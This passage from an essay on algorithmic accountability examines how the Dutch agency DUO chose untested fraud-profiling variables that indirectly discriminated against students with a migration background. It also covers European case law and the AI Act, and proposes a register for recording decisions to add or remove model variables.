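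Züger and colleagues report a worry that organisations put a human in the loop of automated decisions so that this person can be held liable. They object that nobody should be liable for a result they have no means to influence. A caseworker who has never seen the list of variables lacks those means.

Digix, the French company that kept gender out of its models, had both problems. Coron and Porcher found that each group usually preferred to pass accountability to others, contrary to what earlier research had assumed. The lawyers relied on controlling what went into the models, and the data scientists pointed to the users as responsible. Nobody challenged the personnel staff for ruling out more complex methods.

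In the course project, the employee who received the suggestions was supposed to answer for the outcome as the nearest human, despite having the least influence over the variables. This matters little if the worst result is an irrelevant course in English, but more for job applicants, who didn't know that a model was scoring them and so had no reason to ask about it. One data scientist recalled that the only issue with applicants was being able to show non-discrimination if someone appealed. Coron and Porcher think the company should answer for models it builds in-house. Applicants would then have someone to sue, but the company still wouldn't know which of its staff to ask about the choice of variables.

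### How a Dutch agency chose its fraud criteria

For eleven years, the Dutch agency DUO, the successor to the student grant organisation that Bovens and Zouridis studied, used variables that nobody had properly tested. Students who had left home received a larger grant than those living with their parents, by up to about €2,000 a year before 2015. In 2009, after press reports about students pretending to have moved out, the education minister announced a plan to stop the abuse. DUO began regular checks in 2012 and made about 24,000 home visits by the end of 2022.

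Most of what is known about the origin of these checks comes from PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation that the education ministry commissioned. PwC studied about 3,500 documents and held 52 interviews. It found that DUO gave each student points on three variables and added them up:

- Age: younger students got more points.
- Type of education: vocational students got the most points and university students the fewest.
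- Distance: the closer students lived to their parents, the more points they got.

A staff member then reviewed the high scorers by hand and decided which ones inspectors should visit. Staff could look up other information, such as housemates or the floor area of the home, and no complete list limited what they could consider. They skipped some groups, including students who lived in student houses, were married or had a child.

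The three variables came out of a workshop with participants from DUO's predecessor, the education ministry, the population register agency and two services that investigated benefit fraud. The participants drew up a profile from their experience, and DUO then filled it in with data it was allowed to use. PwC found no risk analysis behind the profile and no formal validation by an internal or external expert.

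The designers checked their work informally. In 2010 investigators visited about 80 addresses that DUO had selected with the profile, and DUO adjusted the profile afterwards. Because investigators visited only selected addresses, the visits can't show whether the profile does better than picking students at random. The designers also used their own feeling and experience to judge whether the profile seemed logical.

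At that point they had no fitted model to depart from, so they were not overriding any data. But in 2014 and 2017 DUO checked random samples of students to estimate the extent of the abuse. Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces* later used the same samples to test the variables. It found too little evidence that age or type of education was related to abuse. Short distances were related to it in 2014 but not in 2017. DUO had therefore held the data for a first test for about nine years. Apparently nobody had used the data to test the variables, so it would be odd to call keeping age and education a decision against the evidence.

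In the random samples, PwC found that the first step, the profile, also missed 74% of the students who were abusing the grant.

### Who was checked, and who had known

All three variables can act as proxies for origin, though none refers to it. Vocational colleges have a larger share of students from migrant families than universities do. When they leave home, students with Turkish or Moroccan parents also tend to live much closer to their parents than other students do. Skipping student houses added to the effect, because students without a migration background are overrepresented in them.

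PwC had no data on individual students' origins, so it compared neighbourhoods. Among sampled students who had reached the manual review and had done nothing wrong, staff picked 86% of those living where at least 40% of residents had a migration background for a visit, and 63% of those living elsewhere. PwC applied the American "80% rule", under which a process is suspect if one group's chance of a good or bad outcome is less than 80% of another's. For these students the ratio is 63 to 86, or 73%.

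Staff may also have counted distance twice. Algorithm Audit found that staff picked students who lived within two kilometres of their parents more often than the risk scores justified. A short distance had already raised the score, and the manual review criteria probably directed staff to the same students again. The job centre's caseworker made the same mistake with missed appointments.

Some officials had seen signs of the problem before the checks began. Papers for a steering group in February 2010 noted that the selection consisted mainly of vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. A handover document of 2 June 2010 listed as a communication risk that abuse seemed more common among minorities. The version that officials circulated for a meeting on 28 June no longer contained those sentences, and the progress reports to parliament left the observation out.

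After that, the routine reports gave people little reason to ask. DUO's annual accounts of the checks, which it sent to the ministry until 2017, dealt mainly with costs, revenue and the share of visited students who lost the larger grant. Students could appeal, but only two appeals in eleven years raised profiling. DUO handled appeals on paper, so anyone looking for a pattern had to go through them by hand.

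The press finally held DUO to account. In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS op 3 and the investigative platform Investico reported that DUO had checked students with a migration background unusually often. DUO stopped using the profile and switched to random checks. DutchNews.nl (2024) put the number of students accused of fraud at almost 10,000.

The minister told the Dutch lower house of parliament that he had concluded from PwC's investigation that the checks involved indirect discrimination. The cabinet apologised in spring 2024. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, national statistics then showed that students of non-European descent had received more visits even when their risk scores were low. Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority also ruled the algorithm discriminatory and unlawful because the criteria had no objective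 justification. In November 2024 the government announced about €61 million in compensation.

Elish's pattern doesn't fit this outcome very well. The cabinet took the blame, and PwC warned against using its figures to explain individual employees' conduct, because the employees had never seen how the process performed. For years, though, students bore the consequences of the officials' choices, including fines of up to half the money they had supposedly received wrongly, or all of it for a second offence.

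The investigation did not fully explain how the profile came about. Only a few employees had known, the agency could no longer retrieve some of the underlying analyses because the retention period had passed, and two former ministry officials who had worked on the plan declined to take part. PwC could name the organisations at the workshop, but it could not reconstruct a reasoned case for using age, education or distance.

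### What European law reaches

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts only fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The article doesn't regulate who may choose a variable. DUO could also have argued that the article didn't apply, because a member of staff reviewed students by hand before any visit, although in 2017 the profile had already removed 98% of students from consideration.

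The Court of Justice weakened that kind of argument in its 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21). Züger and colleagues explain that a process stays within Article 22 even with a person added at the end, if that person's decision "draws strongly" on the automated output. Producing a credit score can therefore count as the automated decision, even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan. This moves the duty back to the organisation that calculates the score and so controls its variables, but the ruling doesn't require that organisation to say who chose them.

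A 2025 ruling, C-203/22, comes closer. An Austrian woman had been unable to get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her personal data had been used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against hers.

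That right covers the variables a model uses but hardly covers those that someone removed. If the ruling applied to the job centre's score, the woman who lost her coaching could learn how her age and months out of work had affected it. The centre could answer her fully and correctly without mentioning missed appointments, because the model no longer uses them.

The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing. The assessment must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which would be hard to do honestly without defending the variables. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that DUO made no such assessment in 2012 because the requirement only took effect in May 2018. PwC, citing the government's auditors, reports that these checks still had no assessment years later, despite the requirement.

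The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in regulating how a model is designed. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk must document the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. That should cover a decision to drop postcode, and a job centre that builds its own model would count as the developer. Authorities can demand this documentation, but clients can't. The Act's other duties mostly concern the system in use. The system must log events automatically, and the people who oversee it must be able to understand and disregard its output. A log would include the woman's 25% score, but not the reason the model didn't use her missed appointments.

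These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act would probably not have covered DUO's profile, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Three variables that officials picked in a workshop are therefore subject to fewer duties than three that a program found in the data, although the officials had less evidence for their choice.

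### A register entry for the job centre

An organisation can make these choices answerable without waiting for the law, by keeping a register with a short entry for each variable that someone adds, removes or alters for reasons other than the data. The job centre's entry for missed appointments might look like this, using the earlier example in which they correlate at 0.6 with months since the last job:

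| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Remove missed appointments from the model and refit it, 2 March 2026 |
| Requested by | The manager, after complaints from four caseworkers |
| Decided by | The head of the agency, under her power to set internal rules |
| Ground | Clients in outlying districts miss appointments because the buses are bad |
| Loss of accuracy | Explained variance on fresh cases falls from 0.266 to 0.25 |
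| Clients affected | Of 1,000 recent clients, 45 lose a coaching place and 38 gain one |
| What remains | Clients who miss many appointments still get worse predictions, but the gap shrinks by a quarter |
| Alternative rejected | Count only appointments missed on days when the buses ran (the data would take a year to collect) |
| Review | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the bus service changes |

The centre has to settle whether the manager has a mandate before anyone changes the model, because the record has a row for who decided. She may be embarrassed by the row on what remains, since it shows that removing the variable achieves only part of what she wanted. The ombudsman could look up what the model ignores, so he would now have a reason to ask about missed appointments.

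The analyst should present the accuracy figures from the ablation test before the vote, because afterwards people have a decision to defend. It would help if the manager wrote down her reason even earlier, before she sees the figures. If she objects that the variable is unfair to people without cars, the entry shouldn't suggest that her reason was the small loss of accuracy, even though a small loss makes her choice easier. If a lawyer has stopped the centre from collecting a variable at all, the analyst can't run the test, and the entry should give the loss as unknown.

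The review date depends on the outcome the model predicts. Clients who register in March 2026 will not have been followed for twelve months until March 2027, so an earlier review would have little evidence to use. DUO's checks show what can happen without a review. From September 2015, new students in higher education no longer received a larger grant for living away from home, while vocational students still did. As the older students graduated, a growing share of the people DUO checked were in vocational education, so giving extra points for it became less useful for telling them apart, but the process stayed largely the same.

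Bank supervisors also ask for regular monitoring of overrides. SR 11-7, the 2011 American guidance that was for many years the standard text on model risk, told banks to track how overrides turned out, as Bahrain's rule does. If staff overrode a model very often, or consistently improved on it, the bank should suspect that the model needed revision. This monitoring mainly concerns output overrides, but the job centre could use the same data to check a variable. If caseworkers refuse coaching mostly to clients with many missed appointments, they are still using that variable after its removal from the model.

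The centre would also need a few cases that the model didn't select. DUO's routine figures came from students it already suspected, so only the random samples could show how many cases the profile missed.

### Trying out a variable before deciding

Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025), in *Tempo*, present software that lets staff see the effect of a choice while they are still discussing it. It makes predictions from records collected over time, such as hospital files. An analyst uses short commands to specify the variables, the outcome and the cases to include, and the software builds a rough model. Colleagues who do not program can then look at the groups of people for whom the model predicts a high or low risk.

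The researchers tried Tempo on three projects with eight users. In one, they wanted to predict which patients with sepsis would soon need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. An expert in medical data noticed that the patients with the highest predictions had already been given these drugs. Doctors already knew that these patients needed them, so the expert rebuilt the model to leave out patients who had received them in the previous eight hours. A clinician doubted that anyone would start the drugs because of a history of gout, one of the variables the software displayed. The clinician suggested letting the model use whichever variables predicted best but explaining it through more familiar ones, and didn't ask to remove gout. That would keep the accuracy but hide from users a variable they might object to.

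In another project, the team tried to predict which of 7,537 home-care patients would return to hospital. The first model had an AUC of 0.585, and a pharmacy expert found it unsurprising because it relied on conditions such as heart failure. The team then limited the model to patients with kidney disease, where a prediction might be more useful, and the AUC fell to 0.51, barely better than chance. The team learned from a prototype, rather than a finished product, that it had no clearly workable model.

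The people who made Tempo ran these exploratory trials, which had no comparison group. The trials show that non-technical experts can raise specific objections to an early model, but they don't show that these experts make better choices with Tempo than in an ordinary meeting. A saved set of commands would record which variables each version used, but someone would still have to add the reasons.

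Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, put such choices to members of the public through a citizen science website. Participants considered a model that predicts whether Americans have public health coverage, and were asked, among other things, whether it should exclude race, sex, both or neither. Four design decisions allowed 16,352 different models. The researchers used the answers to rule out options that a wide majority found unacceptable. They report that these answers could be better than common practice among specialists, some of whom drop small ethnic minorities from the data.

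Such involvement is rare. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 80 participatory AI projects, only 10% of which let participants help with design tasks such as choosing models or variables. They also warn that organisations may acknowledge people's input and then ignore it. Public input would have let people question DUO's profile early, but it also spreads the decision across more people. If 500 people vote to remove a variable, none of them can answer for the result, so a named official still has to adopt the decision.

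### An open debate in Amsterdam

Amsterdam debated its variables openly and still failed to build a fair model. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. The city left out gender, nationality and age and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. But tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged migrants and people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the data.

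The city also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it.

Amsterdam went ahead with its pilot despite the council's objection, and being open about the model did not show the city which variables would be fair. But the city had said beforehand what it was trying to avoid, measured whether it had succeeded, and gave up within months when it hadn't, whereas DUO kept using its profile for eleven years. The difference may be partly due to timing, because DUO designed its profile long before a national scandal over childcare benefits made Dutch officials wary of such systems, and Amsterdam tested its model afterwards.

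### Would a register drive these choices underground?

People who have to record a choice may make it off the record instead. The Danish caseworkers kept their labels out of the files because clients and managers could read the files. A lawyer who knows that a court might see the register may phone the analyst instead of writing an entry, and someone could write "removed for data quality" instead of "removed at management's request". The sentences that disappeared from the 2010 handover document suggest that officials edit what others may read, although PwC doesn't report who removed them or why.

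That risk is a reason to be careful about what goes into the register. An entry about missed appointments contains nothing about any client, so the Danish caseworkers' worry doesn't apply to it. The entry can name the office that decided and leave out who said what in the meeting. It should also be short, because the Allegheny staff found even the required explanations for single cases tedious. Earlier versions should stay on file, since PwC could establish what had vanished in 2010 only because the first draft survived.

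The centre can also make an unrecorded veto harder to carry out. If the analyst needs an entry number to change the list of variables, a manager who phones her has to record the request in the register first. They could still agree on a false reason, but an auditor could check a claim about data quality by counting the empty fields. A manager therefore risks less in that audit by saying openly that a variable is unfair than by inventing a technical problem.

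This does little about overrides made during data entry. No analyst is involved when a caseworker leaves a field blank, and requiring staff to justify every blank would mostly lead them to invent entries. The centre could instead watch for sudden changes, such as recorded drinking problems halving in one office in a month, and ask the staff as a group what they object to. If their objection leads to a change in the model, they have less reason to work around it.

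An agency with many offices could test whether a register reduces hidden overrides or increases them, which is still an open question. It could introduce the register in half of its offices, chosen at random, and compare how often staff leave fields blank and how often scores change just before a decision. If both rose in the offices with a register, that would support the critics' claim that it increases hidden overrides.
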